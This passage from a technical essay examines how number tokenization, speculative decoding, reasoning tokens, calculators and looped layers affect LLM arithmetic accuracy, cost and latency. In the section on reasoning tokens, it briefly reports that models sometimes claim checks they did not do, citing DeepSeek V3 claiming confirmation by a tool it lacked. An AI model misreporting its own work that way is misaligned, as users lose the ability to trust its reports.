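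The multiplication scores don't rise with the number of forward passes spent writing the answer either. Qwen models normally give each digit its own token, yet Qwen3.5-397B scored about 30 points higher than Qwen3-235B. Llama 4 Maverick, whose tokens seem to hold several digits and so need fewer passes, also scored higher than Qwen3-235B. These models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of digit tokens, but training and size clearly matter more here.

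Baherwani and colleagues report that written reasoning helps far more than filler on the same problems. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved its arithmetic, but neither that nor training on examples gave it a lasting advantage from filler.

A digit also passes on part of the answer, which a filler dot doesn't, so results with filler dots can't set an upper limit on what earlier digits contribute.

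Pfau and colleagues note that filler didn't help GPT-3.5 on common tests. As a control, Singh and Strouse added extra spaces to GPT-3.5's sums. Their result therefore shows that this model didn't use the additional positions, but a newer model might.

The same problem would affect a filler test of the averaging result. A small model trained on BitTokens would have to learn to use the filler, and Pfau and colleagues' models failed to learn this from dots alone. If filler didn't improve its averaging, the cause could be training rather than a lack of serial depth.

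A more direct comparison would train two models to add long numbers starting with the units. One would read its earlier digits as usual, while the other would receive a dot in place of each digit it had written. Both would have the same number of positions and a separate loss for every digit. If the second model did just as well, the written digits would contribute only extra positions and an easier training signal. If it failed on long runs of nines, where the written digit reveals the carry, the difference in accuracy would measure how much the model depends on reading its earlier digits.

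## What digit-by-digit answers cost in tokens and time

On Kreitner and colleagues' long numbers, a model that wrote one token per digit used about eight times as many tokens per answer as a model that wrote each number as a single token. The main drawback is the longer wait, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. The extra tokens improved accuracy little or not at all on most of these tasks, but they clearly helped with averaging.

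### Tokens per problem

Kreitner and colleagues counted the average number of tokens per question and per answer. The table shows these as question tokens + answer tokens.

| Task | Digit tokens | Three-digit chunks | BitTokens | Output ratio, digits to BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 60.5 + 16.0 | 34.1 + 8.5 | 11.1 + 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Sorting | 60.0 + 58.0 | 34.0 + 23.1 | 11.1 + 9.5 | 6.1 |
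| Addition | 32.4 + 16.6 | 21.6 + 9.6 | 5.9 + 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Multiplication | 32.0 + 17.7 | 21.2 + 10.3 | 5.9 + 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Division | 37.9 + 15.4 | 22.8 + 9.6 | 6.1 + 2.0 | 7.7 |

The difference is smaller for input tokens. An addition problem takes 5.5 times as many with digits as with BitTokens, and 3.7 times as many with chunks. Sorting has the lowest output ratio because a sorted list also contains brackets and separators, which no number encoding can shorten.

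The counts almost certainly include a token that ends the answer, because they are 2.0 for every scheme in a task where the model answers with a single letter to place a number in one of several intervals. A sum in BitTokens is therefore one number token and one end token. Without the end token, digit-by-digit answers would need 15.6 times as many output tokens as BitTokens for addition. But the model has to run once more to produce the end token, so the ratio that includes it, 8.3, is a better guide to the compute needed.

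When the task is to find the largest or smallest number in a list, the answer is a single number, so its length shows how many tokens one number takes. The average is 15 with digits, 7.5 with chunks and one with BitTokens. Chunks save only half the tokens, rather than two-thirds, because the decimal point needs its own token and leftover digits need an extra chunk. For example, 5231.41 takes seven tokens with digits and four with chunks (523, 1, the point and 41). Most numbers in ordinary text are much shorter than those in this task, and a number like 578 takes one token with either chunks or BitTokens.

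### From tokens to operations

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the computation needed to run large models. By the same rule, the 117-million-parameter models in the averaging experiment need about 234 million operations per token.

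*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a much larger model, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so each token takes 98 billion operations. The table applies both models' figures to an average addition problem, as if each model could use any of the three schemes.

| | Digit tokens | Three-digit chunks | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written | 49.0 | 31.2 | 7.9 |
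| Operations, 117-million-parameter model | 11.5 billion | 7.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Operations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

An ordinary processor adds two 64-bit numbers in one operation.

The rule overstates the computation for the small model because many of the model's parameters are in the table that turns input tokens into vectors, and looking up a vector takes no multiplication. If the model has GPT-2's usual vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the true figures are about a third lower, but the ratios between the schemes stay the same.

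In some newer models, an output token also takes more operations than an input token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Writing the 16.6 digit tokens of an average sum would then take slightly more operations than reading the 32.4 tokens of the question.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

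An H100, a widely used AI processor from NVIDIA, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so even 4.8 trillion take little time. The delay comes mostly from reading the parameters out of memory, which the processor has to do on every pass.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for a model that runs on one processor with a short context:

time per pass = max(parameter bytes / memory speed, 2 × parameters × requests / arithmetic speed)

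Here "requests" is the number of users whose next tokens the processor computes together. With a single user, an H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each must read 16 billion bytes for each token. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, that takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the processor spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory.

A question takes about as long to read in digit tokens as in BitTokens, because the model processes all its tokens in one pass and reads the parameters once. With 32 input tokens, the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond, far less than the 4.8 milliseconds needed to read the parameters from memory. The same pass also produces the first token of the answer, but every later token needs its own pass. An average sum therefore takes at least 79 milliseconds with digits, 46 with chunks and 10 with BitTokens.

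Measurements also show that writing a token takes longer than reading one. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-7B on an A100, an older NVIDIA processor. Writing 128 tokens took longer than reading the input until the input reached about 2,000 tokens. At that length, writing one token took about as long as reading 16. Total energy use rose in proportion to the length of the output.

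Companies use much less machine time per token by serving many users together, since they can read the parameters once to produce everyone's next token. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can handle about 295 requests at once before the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. Each user still waits for all the passes in their own answer. At full load, the arithmetic for reading the question also matters, so digits take about 6.2 times as much machine time as BitTokens for an average sum, instead of 8.3 times.

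The gap between reading and writing is likely to widen. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

Few users would notice a difference of 70 milliseconds on a single sum, but the delay adds up when a model writes many numbers. Erdil cites a top speed of about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B from commercial providers. At that speed, and with a separator after each number, a column of 10,000 numbers like those in the experiment would take almost 18 minutes to write digit by digit, about nine and a half minutes in chunks, and just over two minutes with one token per number.

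### Memory and room for tables

Every token also leaves activations in the cache for later passes to read. In Llama-3-70B, each of 80 layers stores two vectors for each of eight attention heads, and each vector holds 128 numbers of two bytes. Singh multiplies these out:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A number that takes 15 digit tokens therefore fills 4.9 million bytes of the cache, although it could fit in eight bytes. Unlike the parameters, the cache is different for every user, so serving many users together doesn't reduce the cache memory needed per user.

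This is a serious problem with tables of data, where a model may have to read tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. The estimates below are for a table of 10,000 numbers with one separator each. The long numbers are like those in the experiment.

| | Digit tokens | Three-digit chunks | Single-token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long numbers, tokens | 160,000 | 85,000 | 20,000 |
| Long numbers, cache in Llama-3-70B | 52 GB | 28 GB | 6.6 GB |
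| Three-digit numbers, tokens | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Three-digit numbers, cache in Llama-3-70B | 13 GB | 6.6 GB | 6.6 GB |

The long numbers wouldn't fit in a 128,000-token context window at one digit per token. Ten times as many would overflow DeepSeek-V4's one-million-token window, but would fit if their digits were grouped into chunks. If the table holds only three-digit numbers, single-token encodings use as many tokens as chunks do.

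Newer designs need much less memory to cache each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, about 1/370 of the figure for Llama-3-70B, plus a smaller store for recent tokens. Each token still takes up the same space in the context window.

Most of the extra tokens come from reading numbers, where they add parallel work but no serial depth. In principle, a model could read numbers as single tokens and write them digit by digit. An average addition problem would then take 22.5 tokens instead of 49.0, and the model would still get all the extra forward passes while writing its answer. This would save memory and space in the context window, but little time, because the number of output tokens wouldn't change.

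### Drafting digits and checking them

Grouping digits into chunks is the simplest way to write a number in fewer passes. The model produces all the digits in a chunk in one pass, so it can use earlier chunks when writing them, but not earlier digits in the same chunk.

Speculative decoding speeds up output without changing the tokens. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the draft for 347 + 231 is 5, 6, 8. The full model accepts the 5 and replaces the 6 with a 7. It discards the 8, even though it is correct, because the draft model predicted it after a wrong digit. If the draft had been 5, 7, 8, the full model would have accepted all three.

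When a model picks its tokens at random from its probabilities, the check needs a more careful rule. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the usual one, which accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, *p*ₜ / *p*_d),

where *p*ₜ and *p*_d are the probabilities that the full model and the draft model give to that token. With this rule, the answers have exactly the same probabilities as if the full model had written every token itself. The dependence between digits survives, since the full model judges each digit with the earlier ones in front of it.

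In speculative decoding, the full model can check several digits in one pass only because a draft model has already supplied them. If a digit required another pass of the full model, a much smaller network would usually guess it wrong, and generation would slow to about one digit per pass. Speculative decoding should therefore save the most time where the extra passes contribute least. Draft models often read the full model's activations, so a correct guess may also mean that the full model had already computed the digit. Draft models offer an easy way to test the claim about averages. If they guess the later digits of sums easily but often fail on those of averages, the extra passes probably contribute more to averaging.

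Cheng and colleagues tested their system on live traffic to the two DeepSeek-V4 models, and users received text 57% to 85% faster than with an earlier method that drafted one token ahead. These figures cover all kinds of text, so the gain for numbers could be quite different. A draft model can copy numbers into a sorted list far more easily than it can guess the middle digits of a product. Wrong guesses also waste computation, which matters little on a lightly loaded machine but takes capacity from other users on a busy one.

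### Predicting several digits at once

A model can also predict several tokens in the same pass. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the standard design, which adds output heads to the network, each predicting a token further ahead. These predictions are another kind of draft if the full model then checks them. If the software accepts them unchecked, no digit can depend on which other digits the model picked in that pass.

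Suppose a model computing 347 + 253 = 600 gives equal probability to 590 and 600 because it hasn't determined whether the units carry into the tens. A model that writes one digit at a time would write 5 and then 9, or 6 and then 0. A model that picks the digits independently would write 500 or 690 half the time.

*DA-DLM* (2026) gives a lower bound for what this independence loses, which comes from earlier work on machine translation. It adds up the uncertainty of each token *y*ᵢ given the question *X*, then subtracts the uncertainty of the whole answer *Y*:

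*C* = Σ *H*(*y*ᵢ | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

In the example, the hundreds digit, the tens digit and the whole answer each have one bit of uncertainty, so *C* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. But the bound applies to uncertainty in the data, and a sum has only one correct answer, so *C* is zero for arithmetic. Predicting the digits independently does no harm if one pass is enough to find the answer, but it matters when the model is still unsure, which is also when another pass might have helped.

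Several methods make the tokens from one pass more consistent with each other. Cheng and colleagues add a small step that adjusts each drafted token to fit the one before it, which prevents phrases such as "of problem", a mix of "of course" and "no problem". The simplest version uses a fixed table of which tokens tend to follow which, so it probably helps less with digits, where almost any pair can occur.

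*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) instead gives the network the random numbers that will decide each token, so it can compute what the earlier tokens will be. In principle, this can preserve any dependence between tokens, but the network has to do all the computation in one pass. *BitLM* (Zhuang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) represents each token as 18 bits and uses a small output network to refine a whole block of tokens together over several rounds. Each block depends on the blocks before it, but the main network doesn't run again between tokens of the same block.

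The table compares these methods on a nine-digit answer, with three digits per group where the group size can be chosen and five drafted digits at a time for speculative decoding.

| Method | Passes of the main network | Dependence between digits |
|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 9 | Each digit uses all earlier ones |
| Drafting and checking | 3 to 9 | Each digit uses all earlier ones |
| Three-digit chunks | 3 | Between chunks; digits within a chunk come as one choice |
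| Independent predictions, unchecked | 3 | Between groups only |
| BitLM blocks | 3 | Between blocks; digits within a block adjust to each other |
| Single-token number | 1 | None, as the model writes only one token |

A model that uses BitTokens or FoNE predicts the bits or digits of a number independently, so when several answers are likely, it could also combine parts of them into one number.

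### Cost and benefit by task

The next table compares digit tokens with BitTokens in models that each trained on a single task. The score is the share of exactly correct answers for the first two tasks and roughly the share of correct digits for the others. The token counts don't cover the mean, so its figure is estimated from the other calculations.

| Task | Extra output tokens with digits | Change in score |
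|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 14.0 | +0.001 |
| Sorting | 48.5 | −0.001 |
| Addition | 14.6 | +0.002 |
| Multiplication | 15.7 | −0.021 |
| Division | 13.4 | −0.222 |
| Mean | about 14 | +0.431 |

Digit tokens have almost no benefit for comparisons and addition. When a model sorts a list, it only copies numbers from the question, but it still has to run once for every digit. For multiplication and division, BitTokens are more accurate than digit tokens and represent the answer with fewer tokens.

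For averages, generating the answer digit by digit takes about 14 extra tokens and brings an improvement equal to six or seven correct digits out of 15. If nothing else closes the gap, that improvement is worth the extra fraction of a second. But generating the digits in chunks did as well with roughly half as many tokens, and the extra passes may not be the reason for the improvement. Digit-by-digit answers still use few tokens compared with explicit reasoning, which can take thousands for one calculation.

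### The costs of single-token numbers

Single-token numbers require changes to the model and the software that runs it. The number head of a BitTokens model has its own loss, which Kreitner and colleagues multiplied by ten during training. The head is a single layer and adds almost no computation. But the software normally receives a token from the vocabulary after each pass, so it would have to be changed to handle numerical values too. FoNE encodes only a number's absolute value, so a negative number needs an extra token for the minus sign.

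The software also has to find the numbers in the text before the model can read them, and the parser in the experiments doesn't treat scientific notation such as 6.02e23 as one number. The 64-bit format stores a number's value but not how it was written, so 1.5 and 1.50 become identical, although the final zero may indicate the precision of a measurement or belong to a price. The format also can't distinguish all whole numbers above about nine quadrillion, so the last digit of a 17-digit account number could change. Digit tokens preserve scientific notation, final zeros and every digit of long numbers. Kreitner and colleagues suggest separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals to help with formatting, but leave this to future work.

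They also tested BitTokens only in small models. Learning to read and write numbers this way didn't make those models worse at predicting ordinary text. It is still unknown whether a large model using BitTokens could recall dates and other numerical facts, or solve word problems that mix numbers with text.

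## Explicit reasoning for a single calculation

Writing a long answer digit by digit takes about 15 more tokens than writing it as a single-token number, while explicit reasoning can take thousands. When GPT-5 reasoned before multiplying two long numbers, it generated 8,749 tokens on average, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 14.2% to 97.8%. Kreitner and colleagues, who measured this, hope that better number encodings could make much of that reasoning unnecessary. Their results with small models support this for single multiplications and divisions, but not for calculations with several steps.

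### Eight models on nine tasks

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight large models from 2025 on the same nine tasks they had given their own small models, with 500 problems per task and numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They ran five of the models both with extensive reasoning and with little or none, and the other three at one setting. They told the models to give only the answer and not to use calculators or code. They couldn't check whether the companies' systems used tools anyway, so they treat the scores as upper bounds.

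The table shows GPT-5's results on the six calculation tasks. An answer is exact if its first 15 significant digits are correct.

| Task | Exact, minimal reasoning | Exact, high reasoning | Tokens, minimal | Tokens, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 22 | 16,165 |
| Mean | 33.2% | 73.8% | 20 | 3,613 |
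| Exponentiation | 2.4% | 46.8% | 21 | 28,086 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 21 | 19,709 |

The lowest scores partly reflect how strict the test is. On the standard deviation, GPT-5 with high reasoning had a partial-credit score of 0.744, or roughly 11 correct digits out of 15. The question also didn't specify whether to divide by the length of the list or by one less, and a model that used the second convention would have scored almost nothing. On the mean, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b with reasoning all got between 71% and 74% of answers exactly right, although they used from 446 to 4,821 tokens. Such different models are unlikely to reach such similar scores by chance, so some of the remaining errors may come from how the test rounds the last digits.

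Models that used more reasoning tokens weren't reliably more accurate. In multiplication, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% right with 1,820 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.8% right with 13,698. Calculating averages took much less reasoning than multiplying. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.8% of averages right with a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, and only 67.6% with a budget of 32,768. The same increase roughly doubled its multiplication score, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

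The runs without reasoning also allow a rough comparison of digit tokens and chunks in large models. On an averaging problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 used 19 and 20 tokens per answer and got 40.8% and 37.2% exactly right. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick used 12 tokens and got 42.6%, 44.0% and 34.6%. (Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models with larger number tokens, but Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, which fits the length of its answers.) The models differ in many other ways, but digit-by-digit output gave no visible advantage here, even on the task where it helped small models most.

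### Models from 2026

Newer models multiply long numbers more reliably, and some need far fewer tokens. *LLM Mental Math* (2025, updated June 2026), an informal test by a programmer who publishes as sanand0, gave models seven multiplications, five times each, and let them write out their steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. No model was marked correct on that product in May 2025, but that run checked answers against a value the software had rounded, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong.

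*llm calculations v02*, a public log from July 2026, also records token counts. GPT-5.5 correctly computed four products such as 345715 × 1567153 without a calculator, using 101 to 218 output tokens for each. The visible replies account for at most about 20 of those tokens, so the rest were presumably hidden reasoning. The factors are shorter than many in the 2025 test, but the difference from GPT-5's 8,749 tokens is still large.

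Some of the 8,749 tokens were probably unnecessary. The compact layout that Deng, Choi and Shieber used to train small models takes 3*n*² + *n* − 6 tokens for *n*-digit factors, or 148 for seven digits and 878 for 17. GPT-5 used about ten times as many tokens as this layout would need for two 17-digit numbers. GPT-5.5's counts are close to the layout's.

The best models no longer need written reasoning for short products, but small models often get them wrong without it. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit products right in the no-reasoning test by Baherwani and colleagues. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) had five small models directly answer 16,991 multiplication problems with factors of one to four digits, and the best got 60.8% right. Gemma-4-E2B, which writes one digit per token, got only 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit products right, so the extra passes helped it little.

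Ni compared Gemini 3's token use and accuracy at low and high reasoning settings. The model used 293 tokens per request at the low setting, none of them for reasoning, and 6,247 at the high setting, of which 6,084 were for reasoning. On the longer numbers, the high setting raised accuracy by 28.7 points on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, but by only 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats. One would expect this if the tokens mainly provide working space. On another benchmark, where the arithmetic was easier to do directly, Gemini 3 scored 77.0% at the low setting and 77.2% at the high one.

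### What reasoning tokens can hold

In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B calculated 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote the partial products correctly, 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. A direct answer would have contained only the digits 4, 8, 9 and 8, without either partial product. Writing the steps out let later forward passes read both products, and it lets a reader see that the mistake was in the addition. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model added the partial products correctly.

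Models do use the intermediate results they write down. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, researchers changed single values in the written steps of a small Qwen model and let it continue. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model's result changed from 59451 to 59471, as it should if the model was using the carry. But when one factor's digit was 1, the model often copied the other factor and ignored the altered steps. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers removed all the words from the reasoning and left only numbers and symbols, so the intermediate results were evidently the useful part.

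Free-form notes also let a model choose a method that suits the numbers. One model in sanand0's test rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 before multiplying. A model can check its result too, though it sometimes reports a check it didn't do. DeepSeek V3 claimed to have confirmed a product with a "reliable computational tool" that it didn't have.

Models use more reasoning tokens on harder problems. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), they averaged 2,702 tokens on ordinary addition and 7,391 on multiplication in base 7, which is much less familiar. Even to add two one-digit numbers, gpt-oss-120b used 115 tokens.

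### Would better number encodings shorten the reasoning?

Kreitner and colleagues argue that single-token numbers could reduce models' dependence on long reasoning. The table compares GPT-5 with their small BitTokens models, which output one number token and an end token. All figures are partial-credit scores. GPT-5 was tested on a sample of the problems that the small models solved.

| Task | BitTokens, no reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
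|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.998 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.985 | 0.309 | 0.995 |
| Division | 0.995 | 0.295 | 0.967 |
| Mean | 0.534 | 0.582 | 0.961 |
| Exponentiation | 0.391 | 0.190 | 0.786 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.165 | 0.744 |

On single operations, the small models come close to or beat GPT-5 with high reasoning. A BitTokens model trained on several tasks at once got 97.8% of products exactly right, the same share as GPT-5 got with 8,749 tokens. The comparison favors the small models because they trained on 30 million problems of each kind, whereas GPT-5 is a general model. Still, it shows that long multiplication doesn't inherently require thousands of tokens.

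The last three tasks combine several operations, and GPT-5 with high reasoning leads by a wide margin on them. With a better encoding, a model would still have to do the operations one after another, but each could become easy enough that the model only has to write down the result before starting the next.

Suppose a model works through a long problem with 200 intermediate results of twelve digits each. The second row adds ten tokens per step for words and symbols, and the third converts these totals to time at 150 tokens a second.

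| | Digit tokens | Three-digit chunks | Single-token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the 200 numbers | 2,400 | 800 | 200 |
| With ten other tokens per step | 4,400 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| Time to write | 29 seconds | 19 seconds | 15 seconds |

A single-token encoding cuts the tokens used for numbers by 92%, but shortens the whole reasoning chain by only half. Generating numbers in multi-digit chunks instead of single digits achieves most of that reduction.

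The saving would be much larger if the model no longer had to reason about each operation. If all 200 steps were multiplications and each took 8,749 tokens, the chain would need about 1.75 million tokens, and the 2,400 digits of the results would hardly affect the total. A model that found each product in one pass could write the same chain in 2,200 tokens.

Accuracy would then become the obstacle. If each product is right 97.8% of the time, errors are independent, and every step depends on the one before, all 200 products would be right only about 1% of the time (0.978²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.012). At 99.9% per step, all 200 would be right about 82% of the time. Errors would accumulate in the same way in GPT-5's reasoning at the same error rate, but a model that reasons can go back and check a suspicious result.

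The evidence for shorter reasoning is indirect so far. Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small models that answered without reasoning first, and they suggest combining BitTokens with reasoning as possible future work. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* describes the closest experiment, which used special tokens for intermediate values. The tokens that worked well in multiplication held at most two digits. In a task that required finding the best path through a grid of numbers, the tokens held up to five digits, and accuracy fell by 9% on one size of grid.

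The researchers then merged neighboring tokens in the grid task, so the model had to do up to three times as much calculation between tokens. It still got most one- and two-digit values right, but almost none of the larger ones. A chain of single-token numbers would have the same limit, since the model has to compute each number in one forward pass.

### Calculators and code

A calculator or a short program can do the sequential work outside the network. The model writes an expression, and ordinary software evaluates it and returns the result to the model as input. The number of steps in the calculation then doesn't depend on the number of layers or tokens.

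*llm calculations v02* gives a small comparison of the costs. These are GPT-5.5's averages on the four large products, all of which it got right both ways:

| | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 17 | 232 |
| Output tokens | 153 | 37 |
| Time | 5.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Price | 0.47 cents | 0.23 cents |

The calculator adds more than 200 input tokens because the model must read the tool's description, but input tokens are cheap. For two smaller products, including 347 × 147, the calculator saved time but slightly raised the price. Four problems are too few for precise estimates, and network delays affect the times. Accuracy improved more clearly in an older model, GPT-4, which got all four large products wrong without the calculator and all four right with it.

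Kreitner and colleagues object that a model has to recognize when it needs a tool, write the correct expression and wait for the result. They add that a network that hands all its arithmetic to a tool can't use the numbers in its own calculations within a pass. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test of whether models recognize when they need a tool. The test gives models the same kinds of calculation with numbers from 2 to 40, with three-digit numbers, and with numbers between a billion and a trillion, so they have to judge which ones they can do unaided.

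With tool use, the log contains the expression 345715 * 1567153 and the result the calculator returned, so anyone can check the product by running the expression again. The log doesn't show the calculator's internal steps, but this check doesn't require them. Bie and colleagues saw two failures when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, a missing call and a miscopied result, and both would be easy to spot in such a log.

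### Looped layers and fed-back states

A network can also take more sequential steps internally by running its layers several times for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trains such a model to adjust the number of loops for each token, so it can use less computation on easy ones.

Each loop takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass and can't start until the previous loop finishes, so a loop saves little computation or time compared with a reasoning token. But looping doesn't lengthen the text, and each loop receives the previous loop's full internal vectors, which hold far more information than a written token can.

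Small looped models can solve some problems that require many steps. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) cites two such models, which learned Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI benchmark's visual puzzles, but cautions that these are narrow domains. For language models, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that loops can replace a substantial part of a written chain of thought. A model's visible tokens would then no longer show how much sequential computation it had done.

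Another approach keeps the extra positions but doesn't generate words at them. The model feeds its top-layer vector from one pass into the next as input, so it doesn't have to reduce its results to a single word or digit.

Such internal steps may be hard to learn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analyzed a simplified transformer that has to find out which of its inputs determine an answer. If the answer depends on *r* inputs jointly, and no smaller group of them gives any information about it, the training signal shrinks in proportion to *m*⁻ʳ, where *m* is the length of the context. The number of examples required grows roughly as

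*m*^(2(*r* − 1)).

Written steps can break a problem into parts that each combine two inputs, so the requirement grows as *m*². If the model has to skip a step and combine four inputs at once, the requirement grows as *m*⁶. With a context of 100 tokens, these are ten thousand and a trillion, before constant factors.

The proof covers one artificial task, but something similar happened in four-digit multiplication, where small models learned the method once training included the running totals. Li, Li and colleagues likewise trained the internal states to match the written steps those states replaced. They report answers 54.4 times as fast as with written reasoning, at comparable accuracy.

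Both approaches make the working harder to read. A chain of single-token numbers would still show all 200 intermediate results, but a looped model would show only the values it held at the end of a set of loops. Researchers would need to look for the others with probes. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* suggests a compromise in which training supervises the state at selected points. The model would write out some intermediate results and keep the steps between them internal.
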